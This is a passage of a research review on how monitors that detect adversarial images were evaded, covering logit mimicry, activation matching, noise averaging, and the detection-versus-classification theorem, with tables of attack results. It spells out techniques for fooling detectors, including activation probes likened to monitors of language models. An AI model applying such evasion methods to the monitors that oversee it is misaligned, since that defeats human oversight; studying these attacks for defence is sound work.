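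Matching the guide's logits is only partly effective against noise-response detectors, because they also use the network's output on noisy copies of the image. Two images with identical logits can produce different outputs once noise is added. An attacker therefore has to match the guide on noisy copies as well, for example by averaging the objective over many random draws of the noise.

### Why a few numbers constrain an image weakly

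A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If a monitor reads ten activations, keeping them all constant under very small changes rules out at most ten independent directions, which leaves the attacker at least 3,062 in which to alter the image. If the monitor reads only one score, some small change will reduce the classifier loss without affecting the score, unless the two gradients lie along the same line. The attacker usually has even more freedom, because the score can take any value up to the threshold.

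Despite this count, an attack may fail because the remaining directions affect the class so slowly that the attacker runs out of budget. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step toward one requirement undoes progress on the other.

Feather and colleagues showed that two images can look very different and still produce the same late activations. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image. The networks put the result in the same class as the natural image. When the match was at the latest layers, many of the images still looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. People recognised images matched at early layers more easily.

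These searches had no perturbation budget, so they don't show that a matching image lies close to any given photograph. Experiments by Sabour and colleagues provide that evidence for the networks and layers they tested.

A monitor can constrain an attacker more by checking more values. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to the late layers of one network remain unrecognisable, but that images matched to several networks at once can look natural. This could hinder an attacker who wants a picture of a cat to produce the activations of a dog, because matching several networks might make the picture look like a dog. The experiments didn't include such an attacker, so this is only a suggestion.

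The model's training matters too. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Feather and colleagues, reporting that adversarial training did more than any other change to make matched images recognisable, though it didn't close the gap with human perception. Tramèr and colleagues likewise note that the logits of an image from another class are hard to match on an adversarially trained network, and they expected their own matching attack to fail there.

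### Hidden gradients

A monitor can be hard to attack with gradients even if many inputs would evade it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three common causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The computation may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may be random, so that each calculation gives a different gradient. Or it may be so long that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or becomes extremely large.

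Suppose the detector that subtracts the second number from the first rounds its score to 1 for "flag" or 0 for "pass". Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the detector makes the same decisions as before, and (0.5, 0.4) still passes. An attacker can find that input by trying different values, or by using the original smooth score as a guide and checking the result against the rounded detector.

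Tramèr and colleagues studied a network that kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image altered which activations survived, so the loss jumped up and down. The gradient at any point was correct, but only for a very small region around that point. They averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near the image to find the overall slope, and the attack then succeeded on every image.

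Randomness can remove some solutions as well as make them harder to find. Suppose the detector in the two-number example adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to its score before comparing it with the threshold of 0.2. The input (0.5, 0.4), with a score of 0.1, now passes only 60% of the time. To pass every time, the attacker has to raise the second number to at least 0.8, which is still well within the budget. Carlini and Wagner found a similar effect with the dropout detector. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times larger, but they were still too small for people to see.

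An attacker can handle this kind of randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to retry. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier mislabelled it.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing because of hidden gradients:

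- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The sign involving unlimited changes is especially clear. With no limit, the attacker can replace the cat picture with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the classifier labels "dog" and the detector accepts. A solution therefore exists, and the attack can fail only because the search didn't find it. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients, so a defence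 can show none of them and still seem strong only because the search failed.

### Why a failed attack may say little about the monitor

Even with useful gradients, an attacker can use the perturbation budget badly. Bryniarski and colleagues call it "perturbation waste" when an altered image meets one requirement by a wide margin but fails the other. For example, the search with λ = 2 in the table lowered the detector's score to −4, far below the threshold of 0.2, but left the input in its original class.

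A better λ may solve the problem, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that a value may work near the end of a search but fail at the start, and that sometimes no fixed value works throughout.

Carlini and Wagner reduced this waste in their attack on kernel density estimation. They replaced the detector's term with one that becomes zero once the image's activations are at least as typical as those of a median training image. Beyond that point, making the image look more harmless no longer lowers the objective. In the two-number example, the corresponding change is to count only the part of the score above 0.2. The minimum of the joint objective is then a successful attack for every positive λ.

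Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two other solutions. The first attack changes the input until the classifier gives the target class, then lowers the detector's score, and returns to the classifier whenever the input loses the target class. The second also removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other requirement. At (0.5, 0), for example, the fastest way to lower the detector's score is to reduce the first number and raise the second by equal amounts. Reducing the first number would move the input back toward the negative class, so the attack only raises the second. Using these methods, they evaded four detectors that had withstood earlier attacks.

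Some objectives would fail even with a perfect search because their best value doesn't correspond to a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in tests of a defence that has a separate detector for each class. An attacker only has to get past the detector for the class the network predicts. The original informed attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which used up its budget on unnecessary changes. Correcting the objective reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

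The informed attack that Roth and colleagues used against their own log-odds test had a related flaw. The test measures how far noise shifts the gap between two logits. Their attack made the wrong label more stable under noise, but it also kept increasing the network's confidence in that label on the image without noise. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 12 on the altered image and by 4 on its noisy copies. The label is stable, but the lead has shrunk by 8, a much larger shift than a natural image would show. To evade the test, the attack also had to keep confidence at a normal level, but its objective had no term for that.

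An attack can also fail because the terms of its objective differ greatly in scale. In their first attack on the dropout detector, Carlini and Wagner built the detector's term from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the rest of the objective. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images. When they rebuilt the objective from logits, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

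The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* requires images to be both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary. Its designers tested it with an informed attack whose objective combined four terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a search could reduce all four at once, and suspected that the term for fooling the classifier outweighed the others. They also found that the attack code used the gradient's raw size instead of only its sign. For a standard classifier loss, that size can range from about 1 to below 0.00001. The apparent trade-off between the detector's two requirements may therefore have come partly from the attack's design.

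These cases show that an attack's failure is informative only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak monitor. Tramèr and colleagues point out more generally that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The cases don't show that every failed attack was badly designed.

### When the argument fails

A monitor can resist an informed attacker if no input within the budget meets both requirements, as with the detector that flags first numbers between −0.9 and 0.9. A defender would have to show this for every permitted input, because one counterexample is enough for an attacker. The protection also depends on the attacker being unable to exceed the budget. That detector is secure if the attacker can change each number by 1.5, but not if the attacker can change each number by 2. In image research, the budget usually stands for changes that people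 won't notice, so an attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes may not have to stay within it.

The argument also fails if the attacker can't get useful information about the score. Hiding the monitor's parameters may not be enough, because an attacker with the model can match activations without them. Hiding the model as well makes this harder. Sabour and colleagues made images that matched a guide image's activations in one network. Other networks misclassified an average of 54% of these images, but usually didn't assign them the guide's class.

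However, an attacker who can submit many inputs may not need a copy of the monitor. Tramèr and colleagues report that attacks using only a classifier's final label can match gradient-based attacks if run for long enough. Keeping a monitor secret therefore protects it best when the attacker also gets few attempts or can't tell which ones were flagged.

Finally, an attacker may be unable to change some statistics without giving up their aim. Suppose a monitor flags working attack code in a language model's answer. Removing the code would lower the score, but the attacker would no longer have what they wanted. This protection works only if the monitor detects the code in every form the attacker could use.

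A monitor can prevent evasion by flagging every input that produces the result the attacker wants, harmful or not. In the two-number example, a detector that flagged every positive first number would be impossible to evade, but it would also flag every harmless input in the positive class. To be useful, the statistic must depend on something that attacks need and harmless inputs lack.

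## What happened when image detectors faced informed attackers?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers attacked many image detectors, using objectives designed for each one. They evaded all the noise-response and squeezing detectors described above, often with changes too small to see, though a few other detectors kept part of their protection. The detectors were research prototypes, and Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defences they attacked in 2020. But image detectors remain the monitors that researchers have attacked most thoroughly, and experiments from late 2026 gave much the same results for simple detectors.

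### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They searched for the smallest change that gave an image a chosen wrong label without triggering the detector, with no preset limit on its size. To measure a change, they squared the difference in each pixel value, added up the squares and took the square root. On this scale, turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes than they would need without it.

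Most of the ten detectors did little to hinder informed attackers. On MNIST, attacks on an undefended network had to change images by an average distance of 2.05. One team retrained the classifier with an extra class for altered images, and the retrained network caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted this network, their attack succeeded every time and the average distance rose only to 2.26. Another team trained a separate network to tell altered images from natural ones. It caught 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but informed attacks again succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

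A third detection network read activations from inside a CIFAR-10 classifier, much as a probe does. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger fixed attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of natural images. Evading it raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 0.169 to 0.227. A distance of 0.227, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about 0.4% of its range, or roughly one of its 255 steps.

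Kernel density estimation, which flags images with unusual activations, did better on MNIST. Evading it raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against a fixed attack, because 80% of the altered images had more typical activations than the originals.

The dropout detector, which measures how much the answers vary when random parts of the network are switched off, was the hardest to evade. It caught 60% of altered images in the first informed attack because of the badly scaled objective described earlier. Carlini and Wagner then took several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and minimised the average loss over all of them, since the answers barely vary if every copy gives the target label. This attack succeeded 98% of the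 time, at an average distance of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken. Even so, a distance of 1.1, spread evenly, changes each number in the image by about 2% of its range.

Fixed attacks had made two simpler detectors look much stronger than they were. The first blurred the image before classifying it, which undid 80% of fixed attacks. But a blur amounts to one more layer of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner included it in the gradient calculation, their attack didn't have to change the image any more than it did without the blur. The second relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered MNIST images. That difference came from the pixels around the edge, which are nearly always black in natural digits and which the attacks had changed slightly. An informed attacker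 can leave those pixels unchanged, and the difference didn't exist on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether images designed to evade a copy of a detector, trained on other data, got past the original.

Against the retrained MNIST classifier, 98% of them did, at an average distance of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 that a fully informed attacker needed. Almost all of the increase came from keeping the classifier secret. The detector added little, since the same procedure needed 5.1 against a network with no detector.

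For the detector on inner layers, the attacker had the real classifier and lacked only the detection network. The attack transferred to that network 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the images were 28% larger. For kernel density estimation, the attacker had 5% of the training images and the defender had the other 95%. The attack still succeeded, with no increase in distance from the original images.

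Attacks built on a copy of the dropout detector also worked on the original 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% with changes to the image that were 15% larger. Such an attack already has to work whichever units dropout turns off, so it tends to work on an unfamiliar network too. Carlini and Wagner consider it a strength of the detector that an attack with full knowledge was almost as hard as one without.

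In all these tests, the attacker knew which kind of detector to copy and how to train it. An attacker who had to guess might have done worse.

### Feature squeezing and combined detectors

He et al. attacked feature squeezing in 2017, counting any wrong label as a success. The colour filter rounds pixel values and gives no useful gradient, so they followed gradients only through the original image and the smoothed copy. They checked the image against all the branches during the search, and ran the search from several random starting points. The attack succeeded on every image they tried.

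| Average distance needed | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Smoothing alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combined detector more than tripled the change an attacker had to make to an image. The resulting distortion, which He and colleagues still call very small, exceeds the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. Xu and colleagues also found a 1% attack success rate under a strict limit on the change to each pixel. Together, these results suggest that squeezing gave handwritten digits some real protection.

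It gave photographs much less protection. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had an average detection score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the natural images they came from. The combined detector also seems easier to evade than colour reduction alone, but that can't be true if both searches found the smallest possible changes. An image that passes the combined detector normally keeps its wrong label after colour reduction, so it would also defeat colour reduction alone. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates how much protection colour reduction gave.

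Attackers could get past the detector even without knowing about it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* tested standard attacks with a confidence setting, which specifies how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest. Raising this setting from 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used, to 50 increased one attack's success rate against the CIFAR-10 detector from 32% to 96%. The altered images' average distance from the originals also rose, from 0.27 to 1.42. Attacks made without knowledge of the detector thus required larger changes than those He and colleagues made, although the two teams used slightly different filters.

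He et al. also tested whether combining several weak detectors produces a strong one. One defence for MNIST combined a general classifier with a set of specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and treated disagreement among them as suspicious. He et al. minimised the sum of all the classifiers' losses, which produced images that every relevant classifier gave the same wrong label. The average distance from the original images was 2.50, 81% more than was needed to fool an undefended classifier.

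One CIFAR-10 test combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately: a network that reads the image, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, and kernel density estimation. The combination flagged an image if any of the three did. Evading all three raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 0.11 to 0.18, but the alterations were still invisible.

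He and colleagues attribute this partly to transferability, since an image that evades one detector often evades another. Their measurements give only mixed support. Images designed to pass either detection network also passed the density estimate more than 90% of the time, but passed the other network only about half the time. Images designed to pass the density estimate passed each network only about a fifth of the time. An attacker could evade all three detectors without relying on transferability, by running a single search that lowered the highest of the three scores until all of them were acceptable.

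### Imitating the logits of natural images

The log-odds test flags an image if random noise moves its logits unusually far toward another class. Hosseini and colleagues defeated it in 2019 with adversarial images whose logits mimicked those of natural images. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network with 92.7% accuracy, and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

For each class t, they calculated two average lists of logits from natural images that the network assigns to that class. One list, h_t, comes from the images as they are. The other, h′_t, comes from noisy copies. The attack then looks for the image x′ with the lowest value of

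0.25 · ‖f(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖f(x′ + η) − h′_t‖

Here f(x) is the full list of logits for x, η is random noise, and the double bars give the distance between two lists. The objective has no separate term for fooling the classifier or for passing the detector. If an altered picture of a cat has the logits of a typical dog picture, the network labels it "dog". If its noisy copies also have typical logits for dogs, the log-odds test detects nothing unusual, because it uses only the logits of the picture and its noisy copies.

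In the earlier example of a cat picture labelled "dog", noise raised the gap between the logits (cat minus dog) from −3 to 0.5, which gave a standardised score of about 3.9. Suppose natural dog pictures have average logits of 5.5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and their noisy copies average 5.2 and 4.1. An attacker who reproduces these four numbers gets a gap of −1.5 without noise and −1.1 with it. The gap rises by 0.4, the average for natural images, so the score is (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0, and the network still answers "dog".

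Hosseini and colleagues compared this mimicry attack with a fixed attack and with the approach of averaging the usual attack over noisy copies, which Roth and colleagues had used against their own test. Hosseini and colleagues also ran the attacks against their own detector, the small neural network trained on the logits of images and their noisy copies. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

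| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Averaged over noise | 3.6% | 74.9% |
| Mimicry | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The attack that averages over noise worked well against the log-odds test only at this noise level. When the defender used noise ten times as strong, the test caught 58.4% of those attacks. The mimicry attack worked at all four noise levels tested, and neither detector caught more than 2.2% of its images, even at a 5% false positive rate.

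At the 1% setting, the log-odds test flagged altered images less often than natural ones, probably because the attack aims at the average for each class, while natural images are scattered around it.

Roth and colleagues had conjectured that altered images sit in narrow cones surrounded by the true class, which would explain why the test had seemed to work. But the cones were a feature of particular attacks rather than of altered images in general. Hosseini and colleagues found them around images from the fixed attack but not around their own mimicry images, for which the true class did not become the most likely answer at any noise level.

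Tramèr and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack and explained why the earlier one had failed. Before standardisation, the test's score is the predicted class's lead over the other class without noise plus the other class's lead over the predicted class with noise. In the example above, the original attack scored 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, while the mimicry attack scored 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4.

Attacks that search for the smallest change produce a small lead that noise easily reverses, while those that minimize the loss produce an abnormally large lead that averaging over noise doesn't correct.

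Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their logits matched those of a single natural image from another class, instead of a class average. They used the released code for the log-odds test and the wide network on which Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4% detection of informed attacks. When they matched the logits without adding noise, the classifier misclassified every altered image, and the test flagged 17% of them. A slower version of the test, which uses ten kinds of noise, flagged 10%. When they also matched the logits on noisy copies, detection fell to 0%.

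Two teams evaded the log-odds test on different networks with slightly different targets, but both attacked classifiers with ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the test would work on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match.

### Retraining a detector against its attacker

A defender who learns of the mimicry attack can train a detector on it. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, the new detector caught 62.7% of mimicry images at a 5% false positive rate, so the altered images' logits must still have differed from those of natural images in some way the detector could learn.

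The attackers then added the new detector to their objective:

0.25 · (mimicry loss) + 0.75 · (−log p)

where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the image being natural. Every altered image still fooled the classifier, and the detector's true positive rate fell to 1.7%.

Hosseini and colleagues next repeated this exchange for 25 rounds. In each round, they generated 1,000 new images that evaded the current detector, then trained the detector further on those images and 1,000 natural ones. This training made the detector much better at recognising old attacks but barely helped it stop new ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images at a 5% false positive rate, but only 2.9% when they attacked it directly.

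Such training can fail because this detector received only 20 numbers: ten logits for the image and ten averages for its noisy copies. If an attacker can bring those numbers close enough to the values for natural images, the detector cannot tell the attacker's images from natural ones, however long the defender trains it.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that nobody can use logit statistics to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it involved one dataset, one fixed classifier, a small detector and 1,000 attacks per round. A different classifier might make natural logits harder to imitate.

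### Two other detectors from 2019

Yu and colleagues had found an apparent trade-off between their detector's two requirements, stability under noise and closeness to a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that met both, using a simpler method than the original joint objective:

1. Alter the image until the network is very confident in a wrong label. The result is stable under noise but too far from a boundary.
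2. Consider the straight line of blended images between the original and the altered version.
3. Test the midpoint. If it is stable but too far from a boundary, move toward the original. If it is close to a boundary but unstable, move toward the altered version.
4. Keep halving the remaining interval until an image passes both tests. If one fails both, start again with a new altered image.

This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet under the same budget that Yu and colleagues had used, and the detector flagged none of the altered images. The earlier search had caused the apparent trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in the detector's code. The detector estimates how close an image is to a decision boundary by running an attack, and the code scaled that attack's steps poorly. They thought the detector would probably have worked better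 with standard steps, but they didn't test that version.

The other detector belonged to a complicated classifier that uses three networks and a lot of randomness. It flags images whose class probabilities differ from the average for the predicted class. Trying to reduce that difference directly was slow and didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed that the CIFAR-10 version first runs every image through an ordinary network and uses only one layer's activations. They altered images to match the activations of a natural image from another class, and every attack succeeded.

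### An activation probe and three other detectors

By 2021, some published detectors had withstood all known attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four of them, three for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. They used the two search methods that avoid wasting the allowed change to an image on a requirement it already meets.

One of the four, Dense Layer Analysis, is an early method similar to the probes that developers now use on language models. It records activations from an image classifier's dense layers and trains a second classifier on them to separate natural images from altered ones. In a dense layer, every unit takes input from the whole previous layer.

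The other three work differently. The honeypot defence trains deliberate weaknesses into a classifier, then checks whether an image's activations resemble the pattern those weaknesses produce. The "sensitivity inconsistency" detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second network that processes a transformed copy of the image. The ImageNet detector uses statistics of neighbouring pixels and doesn't depend on the classifier.

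In the table, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image the attacker's chosen label and the detector doesn't flag it. Each figure for the informed attack is the best result from the search methods tried.

| Detector | Success in the designers' own tests | Informed attack, budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
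| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% |

The activation probe resisted best at the smaller budget, which allows each pixel value to change by only 1% of its range. At that budget, one search method succeeded 37% of the time and the other 83%, so a team that had tried only the weaker one might have concluded that the probe was fairly robust. At the standard budget of 8/255, both methods succeeded every time. The probe stopped more than half of the attacks only when the attacker had the smaller budget and the defender was willing to flag half of all natural images.

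### Detectors that kept part of their protection

Detectors trained against attacks on themselves were the most resistant. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence with a separate detector for each class. Each detector learns to accept natural images of its own class and reject images of other classes, including images altered specifically to get past it. One version uses these detectors to check an ordinary classifier. The other has no separate classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score.

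The designers reported that the version with a classifier kept 30% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. The better objective described earlier reduced this to 11%. The version without a classifier fell from 55% to 37%. The original attack on this version raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which doesn't necessarily change the answer if the true class's score rises as well. The new attack chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score above all the others.

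These results are better evidence of protection than a high score against a fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and tried ten starting points, which reduced accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They found no sign of hidden gradients and thought further attacks were unlikely to do much better. Still, 37% is lower than the accuracy of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no detector. They suggested that the defence might improve if the detector for the true class also trained on altered images.

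Experiments from November 2026 show a similar division between simple statistics and networks trained against attackers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four simple detectors for small photographs and house numbers. The detectors used the probability of the top class, an "energy" value calculated from all the logits, the distance between an image's activations and the average for its class, and a simple probe on late activations. At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%, 97% to 100% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. On CIFAR-10, the probe ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a natural one only 3% of the time.

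Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did better. It starts as a copy of the classifier, then learns to recover the true label of images altered to fool both the classifier and the current version of the verifier. The system flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. Informed attacks at a budget of 8/255 got past it between 51% and 57% of the time. Without the training on attacks, they got past it almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

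The verifier's protection depended on the kind of change it was trained on. When the attacker was limited by total distance instead of by the change to each pixel, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, compared with 38% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. Image size may partly explain the difference. The distance limit was 3.0, but changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of only about 1.7, so the attacker could make much larger changes than any the verifier was trained on. In a standard STL-10 image, which has nine times as many numbers, the same change gives a distance of about 5.2.

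The verifier and the class detectors that Tramèr and colleagues tested are separate networks that take the image itself as input, so an attacker can't evade them just by reproducing the classifier's usual statistics. But they also lack much of the appeal of a monitor that reuses numbers the model has already computed.

The table below lists the main results. Distances are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different networks and attack goals.

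| Detector | Data | For comparison | Against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | MNIST | Distance of 2.05 with no detector | 2.26 |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Distance of 0.169 with no detector | 0.227 |
| Kernel density estimation | MNIST | Distance of 2.05 with no detector | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | Distance of 2.05 with no detector | 3.68 |
| Feature squeezing, combined | CIFAR-10 | Distance of 0.214 with no detector | 0.601 |
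| Three detectors combined | CIFAR-10 | Distance of 0.11 with no detector | 0.18 |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 96.6% of fixed attacks flagged | 0.3% flagged |
| Logit detector retrained for 25 rounds | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% of ordinary mimicry flagged | 2.9% flagged |
| Noise stability and closeness to a boundary | ImageNet | 49% flagged in the designers' hardest test | 0% flagged |
| Dense Layer Analysis, budget 0.01 | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% of attacks succeeded in the designers' tests | 83% succeeded |
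| Adversarially trained detectors with a classifier | CIFAR-10 | 30% accuracy in the designers' test | 11% accuracy |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | CIFAR-10 | 55% accuracy in the designers' test | 37% accuracy |
| Verifier trained against attacks | CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks got past a simple probe | 57% got past |

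## Is detecting a manipulated input easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly, but by less than it looks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands all changes up to some size can turn it into a classifier that withstands all changes up to half that size, though this classifier would be far too slow to use. Many researchers turned to detectors because classifying altered images correctly had proved so difficult, and a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, while a robust classifier has to work out what the image showed before the attack.

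### Robust risk with and without rejection

Take a natural image x with true class y, and let ε be the perturbation budget. An ordinary classifier f has to name a class for every image. Its robust risk at ε is the share of natural images for which

some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y

where d is the distance between two images. Since x̂ can be x itself, ordinary mistakes count too.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also answer "reject", which combines the classifier and its monitor in one function. Its robust risk with detection at ε is the share of natural images for which

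f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, reject}.

Under the first condition, a rejected natural image is a failure, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. Under the second, an altered image is a failure only if the detector accepts it and assigns it the wrong class. Suppose a detector misclassifies 4 of 100 natural images and rejects another 3. If an attacker can find an accepted, wrongly labelled version of 13 of the other 93, the robust risk with detection is 20%. Robust accuracy is the remaining 80%.

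### Turning a detector into a classifier

The classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and answer with the class it names for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on x at budget ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector names a class for x̂, that class must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will always find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted image x′ first. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

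d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector must label it y. The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every image within ε/2 of x. Its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk at ε, and it makes no more mistakes on natural images than the detector.

An example with single-number inputs shows why the budget halves. Suppose the natural input is 0 and its class is "cat". The detector outputs "cat" from −3 to 3, rejects all other inputs up to a distance of 8, and outputs "dog" beyond that, so it is robust at a budget of 8. If an attacker moves the input to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8. The detector accepts only the inputs from 0 to 3 in that range, so the classifier outputs "cat". If the attacker moves the input to 6, the detector also rejects it,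 but the classifier searches from 2 to 10 and may return "dog" because the range includes inputs above 8.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two digits of 000 flip, the receiver gets a string that is neither 000 nor 111 and knows there was an error. The receiver can also try to repair the message by choosing the nearest valid string. This works for 001, but two flips can produce 011, which is closer to 111. The code therefore detects two errors but corrects only one. In Tramèr's analogy, natural images are the valid strings, altered images are the corrupted ones, and the classifier's search is the repair.

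### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, though this detector is also very slow. It runs the classifier on x̂ and searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂.

Suppose this detector accepts an altered cat picture as "dog". The classifier must then label everything within ε/2 of the altered picture "dog". If the altered picture is within ε of the original, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point "dog" too. This is a mistake within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier wasn't robust there.

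A detector built this way rejects any natural image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports accuracy for the classifiers in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each one with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.6% of natural images right, and 75.28% when attackers can change each pixel by up to 8/255. A detector built from it would cover changes up to 16/255, but it would reject or misclassify about a quarter of all natural images. Developers who want false positive rates of 1% or less could not use it even if it were fast.

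### A check on published claims

Tramèr proposed using the theorem to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. In 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at a budget of 4/255. If someone had announced a classifier with 90% at that budget, other researchers would have looked for a mistake. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, although the detector's result sounds less remarkable.

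Few papers on detectors report robust risk directly, so Tramèr estimated it from the figures they do give:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on natural images

For example, Raghuram and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 against attacks with a total distance of up to 4.0. It had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of natural images, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that distance.

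Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a better classifier than any that existed. The table shows the four detectors this report has already described and one that Miller and colleagues published in 2019.

| Detector | Data | Budget | Implied robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier in 2022 at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
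| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Distance of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Dropout and density estimation | CIFAR-10 | Distance of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Noise stability and closeness to a boundary | ImageNet | 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. A detector that fails the check is therefore unlikely to maintain its rates against every attack within the budget, unless its designers had made a breakthrough in classification without realizing it, since none claimed one. The check hadn't predicted anything at that point, because attackers had already defeated several of the detectors.

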